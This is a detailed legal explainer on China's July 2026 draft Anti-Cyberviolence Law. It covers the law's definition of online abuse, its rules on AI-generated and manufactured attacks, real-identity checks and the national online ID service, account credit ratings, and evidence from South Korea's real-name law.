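# China's 2026 draft cyberbullying law and its rules on AI-generated abuse

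## What the draft law is and where it stands

The Anti-Cyberviolence Law of the People's Republic of China (draft for comment) is a proposed Chinese statute against online abuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published it on 29 July 2026 and took comments until 28 August. China already has rules on online abuse, including a CAC regulation in force since August 2024, but no national statute devoted to it. The draft would add duties concerning abuse that people make or spread with artificial intelligence. In early December 2026 it was still a draft, and there were no news reports that the national legislature had begun to consider it.

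The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released the draft with a short notice, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见的通知* (2026), which states that the CAC wrote it with other, unnamed departments. Under Article 1, the law is meant to prevent, stop and punish cyberviolence, protect the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations, and safeguard national security and the public interest. Its purpose is therefore wider than protecting individuals, since companies can also be victims and national security is a stated aim. *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan* (Du, 2026) reports that Zhu Wei, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, nonetheless described the law as primarily protecting individual rights, with a shift from punishment after the event to prevention. Prevention does feature throughout the draft.

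The draft has seven chapters and 60 articles, according to *反网络暴力法公开征求意见* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Chapter 1 (Articles 1 to 10) defines cyberbullying, sets the law's scope and divides the work among state bodies. Chapter 2 (Articles 11 to 22) covers platforms: identity checks, monitoring, AI-generated abuse, removal, evidence and appeals. Chapter 3 (Articles 23 to 27) covers government departments. Chapter 4 (Articles 28 to 36), titled "social co-governance", covers schools, parents, trade bodies, influencers and the agencies that manage them. It also contains the bans that apply to everyone. Chapter 5, on judicial protection, starts at Article 37 with court injunctions. The next chapter covers legal liability, including fines for platforms of up to 10 million yuan. The last is probably a brief chapter of supplementary provisions, as is usual in Chinese statutes.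 Twelve articles address platforms and five address government departments, so private companies would do most of the daily work.

### The term *wangluo baoli*

The draft prohibits *wangluo baoli* (网络暴力), literally "network violence", which newspapers shorten to *wangbao*. English writers have not agreed on a translation. Those who advise businesses tend to stay close to the Chinese and use "cyberviolence", as in the law firm CMS's client note *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* (2026) and a call for members' comments from USITO (2026), an American technology trade association. Journalists mostly prefer "cyberbullying". Wang and Woo (2026) used it for Reuters in *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse*, and Caixin's *China Drafts Sweeping Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Targets Tech Platforms* (2026) calls the statute the "Anti-Cyberbullying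 Law". Xinhua's English report, which China Daily ran as *China mulls law against cyber abuse* (2026), uses "cyber abuse", and Du used "cyber abuse", "cyberbullying" and "online violence" in a single article.

All of these names refer to the same document. "Cyberbullying" is the most familiar but probably the most misleading, because English speakers associate it with schoolchildren. Most of the draft concerns adults, and much of it concerns crowds of strangers who attack one person at once.

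Chinese scholars have also disagreed about how to define the term. Liu (2023) sorted the existing definitions by breadth in *网络暴力治理的法治化转型及立法体系建构*. The narrowest covers only direct attacks on a victim, such as insult and defamation. A broader one adds harassment, and the broadest also includes acts that the victim never notices. Liu favoured the broadest, arguing that abuse exists whether or not its target is aware of it. The test in Article 2 of the draft is instead whether the conduct was concentrated or sustained.

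### Who would enforce it

Article 6 puts the CAC in charge of coordinating anti-cyberviolence work nationwide and has it carry out some supervision itself. The same office also serves the Communist Party's central commission on cyberspace. The police do their own share of the work and pursue cyberviolence crimes. The authorities for education, telecommunications, civil affairs, culture and tourism, health, and broadcasting also take part "according to their duties." The same arrangement applies at the local level. Courts and prosecutors are to prevent and punish cyberviolence through trials and prosecutions.

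Liu Yanhong, the law professor who wrote the 2023 article, compared responsibility for online security in China to the proverbial nine dragons who all manage the water. Agencies, she wrote, competed for cases during state campaigns against online abuse and passed them to one another afterwards. She proposed a statute with a clear lead role for the CAC and a written list of each department's powers and responsibilities. Article 6 provides the lead role but not the list, since "according to their duties" refers only to the duties the departments already have. Article 23 would have the CAC and the other departments set up a joint mechanism and sort cases by type, scale, reach and harm, which may supply the missing detail.

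### The deaths behind the demand for a law

Liu Xuezhou, a 17-year-old who had searched publicly for his birth parents, killed himself in 2022 after many internet users abused him. His lawyer, Zhou Zhaocheng, told Xinmin Weekly (2023) that while collecting evidence he had noticed that some of the abuse was mass-produced by technical means to attract attention and make money from the traffic. He added that in many such cases, many different accounts shared one IP address. Article 31 of the draft would explicitly ban such operations, including bulk-registered accounts.

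The second death had more effect on the debate about legislation. In July 2022 Zheng Linghua, who had pink hair, posted pictures of herself showing her postgraduate admission letter to her grandfather in his hospital bed. Strangers called her a nightclub worker and a monster, and some reposted the photographs with an invented story about an old man and his young wife, according to *Draft guidelines against cyberbullying seek public feedback* (Cao, 2023). Zheng asked the posters to delete their comments, but they ignored her. She complained to the platforms without success, Xinmin Weekly reported. She also turned to the courts. She died on 23 January 2023, aged 23, after hospital treatment for depression.

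National legislators and political advisers then called for a law, according to *Draft law unveiled to combat cyberbullying* (Cao, 2026). Some mainly wanted a clearer definition of the offence. Other deaths also became part of the debate, though some are more clearly linked to online abuse than others. Liu opened her article with the case of a mother in Wuhan who took her own life in 2023, days after a car killed her son at his school and viewers mocked her appearance in a video. Cao also reported on her death, but noted that nobody had suggested the comments were a major cause.

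Public reaction to the draft is hard to measure. Du wrote in the state-run *Global Times* that users supported the law, and that a hashtag about it on Weibo, a large Chinese social network, had passed 7.83 million views by the evening of 30 July. But views don't measure support, and the article quoted only one user, who said platforms should share the blame because many incidents grow when platforms promote them for traffic.

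### The case for a dedicated statute

Chinese law already punishes insult, defamation and the exposure of private information. In April 2026, for example, a diving fan in Guangdong received ten days of detention and a fine for repeatedly abusing the Olympic champion Quan Hongchan, as Cao reported.

According to Liu, the rules that applied to cyberviolence in 2023 were scattered across the Civil Code, the Criminal Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Cybersecurity Law and a number of ministerial rules and judicial interpretations. None of the statutes dealt specifically with cyberviolence, so they applied only when it included some other wrong. For instance, a victim could use the privacy rules if the attackers had leaked private information, but not against people who stalked her online or spread rumours about her. To apply the law, officials had to split a campaign of abuse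 into separate insults, rumours and leaks and judge each alone. Liu thought this hid the scale of the harm and could also leave gaps or punish the same facts twice.

Liu also complained that the rules often imposed duties without consequences for breaching them. A CAC notice of November 2022, for example, required platforms to build warning systems and protect victims but did not specify what would happen to platforms that failed to do so. She also objected that people who joined in online abuse often went unpunished. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicised in August 2023, a well-known blogger responded to a user's abusive private messages by posting them with the user's photograph, and many followers joined in. Only the blogger was held to account, but Liu argued that the followers who posted insults could also have faced civil and administrative liability.

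She proposed what Chinese jurists call a field law, a single statute that gathers the civil, administrative and criminal rules on one problem. China had recently passed two, on organised crime in 2021 and on telecom and online fraud in 2022. An anti-cyberviolence law of this kind would define the conduct, name the responsible agencies, cover each stage from early warning to help for the victim, and end with a chapter on liability. The 2026 draft has nearly the same structure. Liu, by then a vice-president of the China University of Political Science and Law, praised it in comments that Cao quoted in the state press.

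Part of her argument is out of date, because the rules have become less scattered since her article. The CAC regulation of 2024 put many of the platform duties in one place. The stronger reason for a statute today is that it would rank above the existing rules. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made this point to state television and said a national law would also pull the rules together and give them a single authoritative basis, as reported by Li (2026) in *为网暴“划红线” 首部专门性法律将填补哪些治理空白？*.

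### How a Chinese statute outranks a regulation

In China, laws rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, passes some of them at its yearly meeting. Its Standing Committee (NPCSC), a smaller body that meets throughout the year, passes most of the rest. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and regulators such as the CAC issue departmental regulations, which rank lower still and must not conflict with anything above them.

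The NPCSC can enforce this order through a procedure called recording and review. Citizens and organisations filed a record 6,705 requests for such review in 2025, according to *2025 Recording & Review Report* (Changhao, 2026), a newsletter on the Chinese legislature. One successful request challenged a provincial high court's rule that let judges restart the legal deadline for finishing a case whenever the parties changed. The NPCSC's legal staff found that the court had exceeded its authority, because only the national legislature may make rules on litigation systems. By the same reasoning, the CAC probably could not create new court procedures in its own regulation, so Chapter 5 of the draft, which sets out when courts must accept a victim's application, needs the authority of a statute.

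### From consultation to enactment

The CAC, which drafted the law, ran the consultation that closed in August and still has to revise the text in light of the comments. A ministry's bill then normally goes to the State Council, which submits it to the NPCSC. NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People’s Republic of China*, a page that tracks a bill from the Ministry of Public Security, shows this route. The NPCSC usually discusses a bill at three sessions before voting on it, and often publishes the text for another round of comment between sessions.

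The legislative process can take a long time. According to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*, the NPCSC first discussed the Cybersecurity Law in June 2015 and asked for public comments that July. It did not hold the second reading until June 2016, and a third followed. The cybercrime bill has moved even more slowly. It was a backup project in every annual plan from 2021 to 2025, according to NPC Observer.

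The anti-cyberviolence law ranks similarly low in the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the legislative plan for the year. China released the plan on 11 May, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). It lists 15 bills for continued discussion and 19 for a first reading, and cyberviolence is in neither group. "Governing cyberviolence" appears further down, among the preparatory projects, as a topic rather than a named law. Under the plan, the bodies concerned are to continue research and drafting, and any reading depends on circumstances. CMS correctly described the draft as in line with the plan, but the plan does not guarantee a reading in 2026.

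A preparatory project can still move quickly. Revision of the Lawyers Law was on the same preparatory list in May, and by August the legal profession was among the headline topics of an NPCSC session, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026). Cyberviolence was not among those topics, which is unsurprising because the session ran from 25 to 28 August and the CAC's consultation closed on its last day. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration closes consultation on Anti-Cyber Violence Law including user rights* (2026) also records that closing date.

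News searches covering September to early December 2026 found no revised text, no submission to the State Council and no first reading. The draft may still have advanced, since a draft can pass between ministries and the State Council without any announcement. The July text is the latest known version, and its duties are not yet binding.

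## What counts as cyberviolence and which acts are banned

Cyberviolence is not a separate offence in current Chinese law. In September 2023 the Supreme People's Court, the national prosecution office and the Ministry of Public Security issued joint guidance on punishing it, *关于依法惩治网络暴力违法犯罪的指导意见* (2023), known in English as the 2023 judicial opinions. At the launch, Zhou Jiahai of the court's research office said the term covered several offences, such as insult, defamation and infringing citizens' personal information, according to the official transcript, *“两高一部”相关部门负责人就依法惩治网络暴力指导意见答记者问* (2023). The draft would give cyberviolence one legal definition. Platforms would have to apply this definition every day, because their duties to monitor and delete depend on it.

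### The definition in Article 2

Under Article 2, cyberviolence is conduct through a network, against an individual or an organisation, that is concentrated or sustained and infringes lawful rights and interests. The conduct must also take one of four forms:

1. concentrated publication of information containing insults, rumours and defamation, incitement to hatred, "provoking antagonism", threats, or discrimination and prejudice;
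2. unlawful and concentrated publication of other people's personal information;
3. sustained online intimidation or harassment;
4. other cyberviolence that infringes lawful rights and interests.

The conduct must take place online, so following someone home would not count, though posts urging others to do so might. Article 2 does not require messages to be visible to the public, so a stream of threats sent privately could count as harassment.

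Under the draft, the target of cyberviolence can be an individual or an organisation. Earlier descriptions were narrower. The 2023 judicial opinions describe cyberviolence as abuse aimed at individuals, and Liu, writing the same year, described it as arising between citizens. Article 2 does not define "organisation" or exclude any type of body. Under China's Civil Code, companies and government bodies with their own budgets are legal persons, which have rights to their name, reputation and honour. A company or a county government could therefore argue that it was a victim.

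The phrase "concentrated or sustained" separates cyberviolence from ordinary rudeness, but the draft sets no threshold for the number of posts, the number of people or the length of time. "Sustained" clearly covers one person who keeps up the abuse for weeks. "Concentrated" is less clear and could mean many people posting at once or one person posting many times in an hour. Article 2 does not require the participants to have coordinated.

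Finally, the conduct must infringe a right. Article 2 lists reputation, honour (in Chinese law, mainly titles and awards), privacy, likeness and personal information, then adds "and other lawful rights and interests". A crowd can damage a restaurant's reputation with honest reviews without infringing its right to reputation, because the Civil Code generally protects reporting and public scrutiny in the public interest. Speakers lose this protection if they invent or distort facts, fail to take reasonable steps to check seriously false material, or use insulting language. Article 2 doesn't mention the attacker's intent or the seriousness of the harm. Intent may still matter in court, since the lawyer Zheng Jingjing told Xinmin Weekly in 2023 that judges consider it when they decide whether speech infringed a right.

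The clause on insults covers only concentrated publication, not sustained publication. If someone insulted a former partner once a day for a year, a court would probably have to call the conduct harassment instead. The court could also use the catch-all clause, although that clause is circular because it defines cyberviolence as including "other cyberviolence". The opening conditions presumably still apply, so the catch-all alone could not turn a single lawful post into cyberviolence. But it lets officials add new kinds of conduct without amending the law.

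The term "cyberviolence information", which Article 2 introduces in the clause on insults and incitement, is also ambiguous. It could mean any post with that kind of content, or only posts that form part of a concentrated wave. Article 16 requires platforms to stop transmitting such information as soon as they find it, so on the broad reading a platform would have to remove a lone insult that is not cyberviolence. Article 15 may resolve this, since it has the CAC and other departments write standards for classifying cyberviolence information, which each platform then turns into more detailed rules for its own service. Much of Article 2's practical meaning would therefore come from documents that rank below the law.

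### Applying the definition to four cases

A single cruel comment from a stranger about a woman's appearance is not, on its own, cyberviolence, because it is neither concentrated nor sustained. The existing rules on insult may still apply if it is serious enough. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told state television that the wording is meant to distinguish cyberviolence from occasional incidents.

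Suppose a thousand people each leave one angry comment under the same video, without contacting each other. The comments are clearly concentrated from the victim's perspective, but each commenter has made only one remark, and Article 2 does not specify which perspective applies. The content also matters, because a comment that is only angry may contain no insult or threat and infringe no right. If fifty of the thousand comments are vicious, those fifty are the most likely to count, but the draft does not explain whether the other 950 help to make them "concentrated".

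Li Bencan, a law professor at Wuhan University, examined the same difficulty in criminal law in *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构* (2025). He wrote that much of what people post in a mass attack is emotional and only weakly unlawful, or not unlawful at all. He rejected treating every comment as a small contribution to a large shared harm, because that theory suits only major collective interests, such as human survival or a working economy, whereas cyberviolence mainly harms individuals. He would concentrate on people who start, organise or incite an attack. Ordinary participants could still be liable, depending on accumulated quantity, much as the law adds up sums of money in other cases. The draft has no comparable method for deciding when a participant has done enough to be liable.

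If a man posts his neighbour's home address once and nobody reposts it, the publication is probably unlawful, but Article 2 also requires it to be concentrated. That might mean many posts, many details about one person, or details about many people, and one address in one post seems to fit none of these readings. If hundreds of users then repost the address, the publication becomes concentrated, but it is also unclear whether the man who posted first has committed cyberviolence or only those who reposted it have. The Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law would still protect the neighbour, because they apply to single disclosures.

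A consumer campaign against a company is the hardest of the four. Several hundred parents might accuse a baby formula maker of selling a bad batch and urge others to stop buying from it. The company is an organisation with a reputation, and the posts are concentrated. If the accusations are true and the language is civil, the campaign should not count as cyberviolence, because it infringes no right. Posts that get the facts wrong or call the managers murderers could count. The draft does not explain how a platform should treat a campaign in which most posts are fair but some are not. It is much clearer about a rival company that pays for a smear campaign, because Article 4 bans using cyberviolence for unfair competition or marketing stunts.

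### Doxxing and the protection of personal data

Doxxing means publishing someone's personal information so that others can harass them. Chinese internet users call it *kaihe*, "opening the box". An older term, the "human flesh search", describes a crowd working together to identify a person. The details come from the victim's own posts, such as a photograph with a school gate in the background, and from stolen databases, where a phone number can lead to a name, an address and an identity card number.

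Those databases drew attention in March 2025, when Xie Guangjun, a vice-president of the technology company Baidu, apologised after his 13-year-old daughter posted other people's private details during an online argument. Many users suspected that the details came from Baidu's records. The company denied this and said they came from an illegal database overseas. Whatever the source, the case showed that a child could obtain such data easily enough to use it in an argument.

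Article 24 covers how attackers get this information. Before any abuse happens, data protection departments must guide and press platforms to give special protection to data that attackers could use, including social, medical and location data. After a crime, the police must find out where the attacker got the victim's data and pursue the people and organisations responsible. A case that began with abusive posts could therefore extend to a leak at a hospital or delivery company.

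Both duties have limits. The departments must "guide and urge" platforms, but Article 24 does not specify what special protection involves, such as tighter limits on staff access or shorter storage. The police duty applies only when they are handling a cyberviolence crime. Under Chinese law, a 13-year-old is too young to be criminally responsible for this kind of offence, so in a case like the one in March 2025, the police might never have to trace the data unless they were also investigating an adult.

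Chinese criminal law already covers serious doxxing. Under the 2023 judicial opinions, a person who organises a human flesh search, unlawfully collects personal information and publishes it to an indefinite audience commits the crime of infringing citizens' personal information if the circumstances are serious. Between 2019 and September 2023, prosecutors charged more than 36,000 people with this crime and 415 with insult or defamation, according to figures that Li Wenfeng of the national prosecution office gave at the launch of the opinions. The larger figure is not a count of doxxing cases, because the crime also covers people who sell data for fraud or marketing.

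Article 31 of the draft would add a ban on unlawfully handling public information as a means of cyberviolence, even if the victim published it herself. Someone who compiles a woman's old posts, her employer's staff page and her running routes into a profile for a hostile crowd could not defend himself merely by pointing out that each item was public. The word "unlawful" leaves room for ordinary use, since the Personal Information Protection Law lets people use public information within reasonable limits.

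### The bans on users and those who help them

The rest of Article 31 is mostly about manufactured attacks. It bans carrying out cyberviolence by registering accounts in bulk or under false details, trading accounts illegally, creating fake trending topics or manipulating search rankings. It also bans using multiple accounts for fake votes, comments and reviews, or to inflate and divert traffic. Another clause bans using generative AI or personalised recommendation for cyberviolence.

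Every ban in Article 31 depends on Article 2's definition of cyberviolence. Buying fake accounts to praise a restaurant, for example, may break other rules, but it breaks Article 31 only if it is a means of cyberviolence. Article 31 ends with a catch-all for "other acts prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which is narrower than the one in Article 2. It refers only to statutes and State Council regulations, so the CAC could not extend it with a departmental regulation.

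Article 32 bans people and companies from knowingly helping others commit cyberviolence. They may not provide internet access, server hosting, storage or data transmission, and they may not fund traffic, promote content through advertising or process payments. The article also bans illegally supplying personal information, SIM cards or online accounts, as well as any other form of support.

The technical and financial services on the list closely resemble those in Article 287-2 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who knowingly help others commit crimes online. The draft goes further because it also covers helping with cyberviolence that is not a crime. The main protection for businesses is therefore the requirement that they knew about the conduct. A hosting company that rents a server to a gossip site, unaware of what its users are doing, has not broken Article 32. The draft does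 not state whether a victim's complaint with screenshots is enough to prove knowledge, or whether the company may investigate first. This matters because, according to Xinhua, the draft prescribes heavier punishment for helpers, as well as for organisers and inciters.

Article 33 sets separate duties for operators of public accounts with "relatively large influence". They may not use that influence to carry out, organise or incite cyberviolence. They must also manage the comments under their posts and the content of their groups, and act to stop abuse there. The draft sets no follower threshold, so the operator of an account with 50,000 followers cannot tell from the article whether it applies to them.

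In the Beijing Internet Court case that Liu criticised, Article 33 would have required the blogger to deal with the followers' abuse as well as answer for the original post. A harder case is when a popular account criticises someone fairly and its followers turn vicious. The account holder would have to intervene even if they had not incited the abuse. Some account holders may decide it is safer to close comments or avoid naming people.

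Many Chinese influencers work through agencies known as multi-channel networks (MCNs), which sign them, help produce their content and sell their advertising. If an agency finds that one of its accounts is engaged in cyberviolence, Article 34 requires it to take measures such as issuing a warning, setting a deadline for correction, suspending earnings, terminating the contract or reporting the account to the platform. The article does not expressly require agencies to look for abuse.

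If an agency carries out cyberviolence itself, or incites or helps its accounts to do so, the platform must act against both the agency and the accounts. The measures range from warnings to removal from the platform and blacklisting, and the platform must report the matter to the provincial internet regulator. This gives platforms considerable power over agencies, but they may hesitate to conclude that a large agency was to blame because agencies bring them popular content and revenue.

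### Criticism of officials and companies

The main objection to the definition is that it could cover legitimate criticism. Several months before the CAC released this draft, Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticised a separate bill, the Ministry of Public Security's 68-article cybercrime bill, for vague offences and argued that its sweeping provisions threatened human rights. The wording of Article 2 in the anti-cyberviolence draft is open to the same objection.

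The phrase *tiaodong duili*, "provoking antagonism", is the clearest example. CMS translates it together with the neighbouring phrase as "inciting hatred or hostility", which sounds more severe than the Chinese. Almost any argument about a public controversy sets people against each other, whereas defamation requires a false statement and a threat requires some menace. A post accusing a city government of favouring property developers over residents might provoke antagonism even if every fact in it is correct.

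The definition might apply if thousands of people shared that post. The posts would be online and concentrated, and they would target an organisation or the individual officials in charge. An official who wanted them removed could argue that they provoke antagonism and damage the government's reputation. The residents' best answer would be that true criticism infringes no right. A court could weigh that answer properly, but a platform would usually make the first decision. It would have to judge quickly and would face penalties if it left cyberviolence online, so platforms may remove more than the law requires.

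Defenders of the draft have responded to concerns about free expression. Zhi told state television that the draft specifies the rights it protects, and that its requirement that conduct be concentrated or sustained excludes isolated incidents. In his view, the draft is meant to balance punishing cyberviolence with protecting normal expression and "supervision by public opinion", the Chinese term for scrutiny of officials and institutions by the press and the public. In the same report, Li Huaisheng, who heads the internet law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, focused on content, saying that even biased everyday comments should avoid wanton abuse, malicious vilification and invented facts.

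Zhi's argument works well for the lone critic, whose single post would normally fall outside Article 2. It is weaker for public outrage, because thousands of people comment within hours of a scandal, so public scrutiny is often concentrated. The requirement that rights be infringed is the stronger protection, provided that platforms and regulators apply it as carefully as a court would. Li Huaisheng's distinction is sensible, but Article 2 does not contain it. The article lists "provoking antagonism" alongside insult and defamation as a separate kind of content, with no exception for honest, non-abusive criticism.

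The 2023 judicial opinions do contain such an exception. Under point 10, someone who reports another person's crime or misconduct online has not committed defamation unless they deliberately made up the facts or knowingly spread made-up ones. Commenting on or criticising what others say or do is not insult, even if the views are biased and the language somewhat extreme, unless it amounts to wanton abuse or malicious vilification. The rule covers both crimes and lesser offences.

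While the opinions were still a draft, some people had a very similar worry, that a crackdown would have a chilling effect on lawful speech. Zheng Jingjing replied by pointing to the passage on criticism, which the final opinions kept almost word for word. Xinmin Weekly urged more tolerance for remarks in the grey area and for people who merely follow the crowd.

None of the draft's first 40 articles has an equivalent. Articles 41 to 60 cover the remaining court procedures and the penalties. The CAC's published summary, which TMTPost carried as *《中华人民共和国反网络暴力法（征求意见稿）》公开征求意见* (2026), mentions no safeguard for criticism in either part. It lists help with evidence, support for vulnerable people who sue, compensation for mental distress and heavier punishment for organisers. A summary could omit a single clause, so this suggests but does not prove that these articles contain no such safeguard.

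The 2023 opinions could remain in force after the law passed, but they would not close the gap in protection for honest critics. Point 10 narrows only the offences of insult and defamation, so it would not cover "provoking antagonism". The opinions are also addressed to courts, prosecutors and police, while platforms and the CAC would make most of the early decisions under the draft. Moving point 10 into Article 2 and extending it to all the kinds of content listed there would protect honest critics more reliably, without weakening the rules against threats, doxxing or organised abuse.

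## Checking users' real identities

Article 12 would bar platforms from offering posting, instant messaging and similar services to people who refuse to give their real identity. Platforms would have to ask for it when they sign an agreement with a user or confirm the service. Wang and Woo listed this duty among the draft's key details. The Cybersecurity Law, the E-commerce Law and the law on telecom and online fraud already contain versions of it, as Hu Ling, a law scholar at Peking University, explained in a 2024 interview, *“网号网证”要来了，会怎样*.

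Most users have met the identity requirement by giving a phone number, according to Hu. Phone companies sell numbers only to identified customers, so an app can rely on the phone company's check without seeing an identity card. CAC draft rules from 2021 let users choose a screen name instead of displaying their real name, as long as the platform had their real identity, according to Xinhua's *China mulls real-identity registration of internet user accounts* (2021).

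A phone number shows who registered an account but not who is using it. The owner can sell the account or lend out the SIM card, letting someone else post under the owner's identity. Articles 31 and 32 ban much of this trade, and Article 13 adds a way to detect it.

### The second check

Under Article 13, a platform that finds a risk of cyberviolence must promptly re-verify the identities behind "abnormal accounts", using the national network identity service or other means. It must also take steps such as warnings and traffic limits.

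Re-verifying users' identities works best against manufactured attacks, like those Liu Xuezhou's lawyer described, and does much less against a crowd of real people. If one person rents 200 accounts and uses them to post the same insult about a woman within ten minutes, that person probably can't pass 200 face checks, and the platform can stop the accounts. But if 200 real people post the insult, each of them can pass the check.

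The draft does not define an abnormal account or specify what kind of check is enough. The type of check matters for rented accounts, because an owner can easily give a renter the password, but the renter would struggle to pass a face check. Article 13 also does not state what happens to users who ignore the request. Article 12 suggests that they would lose the ability to post, and Article 22 would let them appeal against a restriction, but only to the platform that imposed it.

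The police ministry's cybercrime bill contains a similar rule for accounts with "abnormal operations". Human Rights Watch thought this wording pointed to automated identity checks. Software would probably choose which accounts to check under the anti-cyberviolence law too, since large platforms have too many users to do it by hand. It might also flag someone who rarely posts but suddenly writes thirty comments about a local scandal.

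### How the national identity service works

Six government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security and the CAC, issued the rules for the national online identity authentication service, *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), which took effect on 15 July 2025. The service gives a person a "network number", a string of letters and digits that corresponds to their legal identity but contains no readable personal details. It also issues a "network certificate", a digital credential that carries the number. In *什么是国家网络身份认证？* (2025), Zheng Fang, a professor at Tsinghua University, compared the network number to an identity card number because it is unique and lasts for life. Unlike the network number, an identity card number reveals its holder's birth date, sex and place of registration.

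To enrol, people download an app and use a phone with NFC, the short-range radio used for contactless payments. Tsinghua University's guide for its account holders suggests borrowing a relative's phone if necessary, because enrolment happens only once. To link a university account, the user scans a code on the screen, then blinks, turns their head and opens their mouth for the camera. The service also accepts passwords and one-time codes, according to China National Radio (2026).

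If a platform needs to verify a user but does not need to keep identity documents, the state service may send it only the result of the check. The platform may not then also ask the user for a name or identity card number, unless another law requires it or the user agrees. Where a law requires the platform to keep identity details, the service may supply the minimum necessary with the user's consent. The official drafting note of 2024 gave as the reason that platforms had been using the real-name rules as a pretext to collect too much personal data.

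The identity data stay on the state's platform, as Zheng explained in *什么是网号、网证？* (2026). The rules limit the platform to data necessary for identity checks. It may not pass the data on or use them for anything else without a person's separate consent, unless laws or administrative regulations provide otherwise. It need not notify people about its use of their data where the law requires secrecy. The police ministry and the CAC oversee the service and would also punish breaches of its data rules, so no independent body supervises it under these rules.

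Each check passes through the state platform, so the platform could presumably record which app a person used and when. The rules do not specify whether it keeps such a record or for how long. The service is an improvement for people who mainly fear leaks from private companies, but it offers little to those who fear the police.

### Voluntary use and uptake

Enrolment is voluntary. Platforms may choose whether to connect to the service, and those that do must treat people who prove their identity in another way equally. Article 13 of the draft keeps this choice by allowing "other means", but pressure to use the service could still grow. The police ministry's cybersecurity bureau (2026) counts 25 laws, regulations or policy documents that mention the service or encourage its use as a first choice, including eight added in the first year, and the draft would add another.

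The bureau reported 40 million enrolments, 90 million app downloads and 280 million identity checks by July 2026, or about seven checks per person enrolled. China had 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026), so about 3.6% had enrolled. Most people asked to re-verify would therefore have to enrol or use another method.

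Adoption of the digital identity service is further along among platforms than among their users. More than 530 apps, mini-programs and websites had connected to it, and WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and Xiaohongshu all let users log in through it. WeChat was also using it for account security, partly to catch people who use an account registered in someone else's name, which is close to what Article 13 would require. Government use is still expanding. China National Radio reported that in November 2026 the Chongqing police began accepting the digital identity for 38 online services, including certificates of no criminal record.

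Before the service began, the human rights groups CHRD and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China’s Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that it would further restrict free expression and access to information, and hinder human rights defenders' work. Low uptake has limited that danger so far, but a law that sent users to the service during public controversies would increase it.

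### Credit ratings for accounts

Article 20 would require platforms to sort user accounts into classes and grades and to count cyberviolence in their credit ratings. A platform would lower an offending account's rating and adjust its services to match. The draft leaves the details to other laws and to the platform's user agreement. It doesn't list which services an account could lose, such as live-streaming or commenting, or how a user could regain a higher rating.

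The idea resembles a proposal by Zhou Zhaocheng, Liu Xuezhou's lawyer. In 2023 he told Xinmin Weekly that real names and location displays could only show where abuse came from. He wanted platforms to deduct points for abusive posts and supervise the account as a whole, so that users could not continue under a new screen name.

Article 20 only partly achieves this, because it refers to the ratings of accounts rather than people. A user with two accounts on one platform might keep a good rating on the second, and the article doesn't require companies to share ratings. The national service's privacy protections could make the problem harder, because a platform that receives only confirmation that a user is real may not be able to tell that two accounts belong to the same person. The same difficulty would affect Article 16's ban on re-registration for blacklisted accounts.

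Under Article 20, these ratings would have consequences only on the platform and are not a national score for citizens. Losing reach or income there can still be serious for someone who earns a living from an account. The cybercrime bill goes further because it would let the authorities enter violations in people's personal credit files, as Human Rights Watch noted.

### What South Korea's real-name law changed

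South Korea had a similar rule from July 2007 to 2012. People had to verify their identity before posting on large websites but could still use nicknames, as in China. The law covered 37 sites at first and 153 after it was extended in 2009. Politicians had backed it to curb libel, false rumours and abuse after several celebrities killed themselves, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

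The most favourable evidence comes from *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012), which measured the share of posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political discussion forums before and after the law took effect. On a forum that used nicknames, the share fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the change to 3.71% in the 60 days after, and from 5.58% to 3.26% when the comparison covered six months on either side. In the matching 60-day periods a year earlier, swearing had risen. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share barely changed, from 4.66% to 4.71% in the 60-day comparison.

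The fall on the first forum is substantial, but it is unclear whether individual users became more polite. Cho and Kim also followed people who had sworn in the month before the law. Those who posted only once that month became less likely to swear again, while the heaviest posters became more likely to. Part of the overall fall may therefore come from a change in who was posting. The law also applied to both forums, so the study had no comparable forum that was exempt.

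The Korea Communications Commission, the national regulator, found a much smaller effect, with malicious comments falling by only 0.9% (Poynter, 2012). They had made up 13.9% of messages in 2007, according to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*. If the 0.9% drop was in percentage points, about one in fifteen malicious comments disappeared. *Identifying the Problem* (2009), an article in the *Journal of Korean Law*, also called the system "relatively ineffective" at reducing online libel.

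*The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) found more abuse on websites that checked identities. The study covered 13,219 comments on 26 news sites during the campaign for the April 2012 election, when some sites had already stopped enforcing the law. Swearing or name-calling appeared in 18.1% of comments on sites that still verified users and 11.5% on those that did not. It was also less common among people who chose to log in with a social media account (10.7%) than among those who did not (17.0%).

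This does not prove that identity checks cause abuse, because sites chose whether to keep the checks and their audiences differed. Heavy commenters wrote almost half the comments on the verified sites but only about a fifth on the others. The gap in abuse remained when Cho and Kwon matched similar commenters, but matching can't remove every difference between the audiences. Their results are still evidence that the checks don't deter much abuse, at least during an election.

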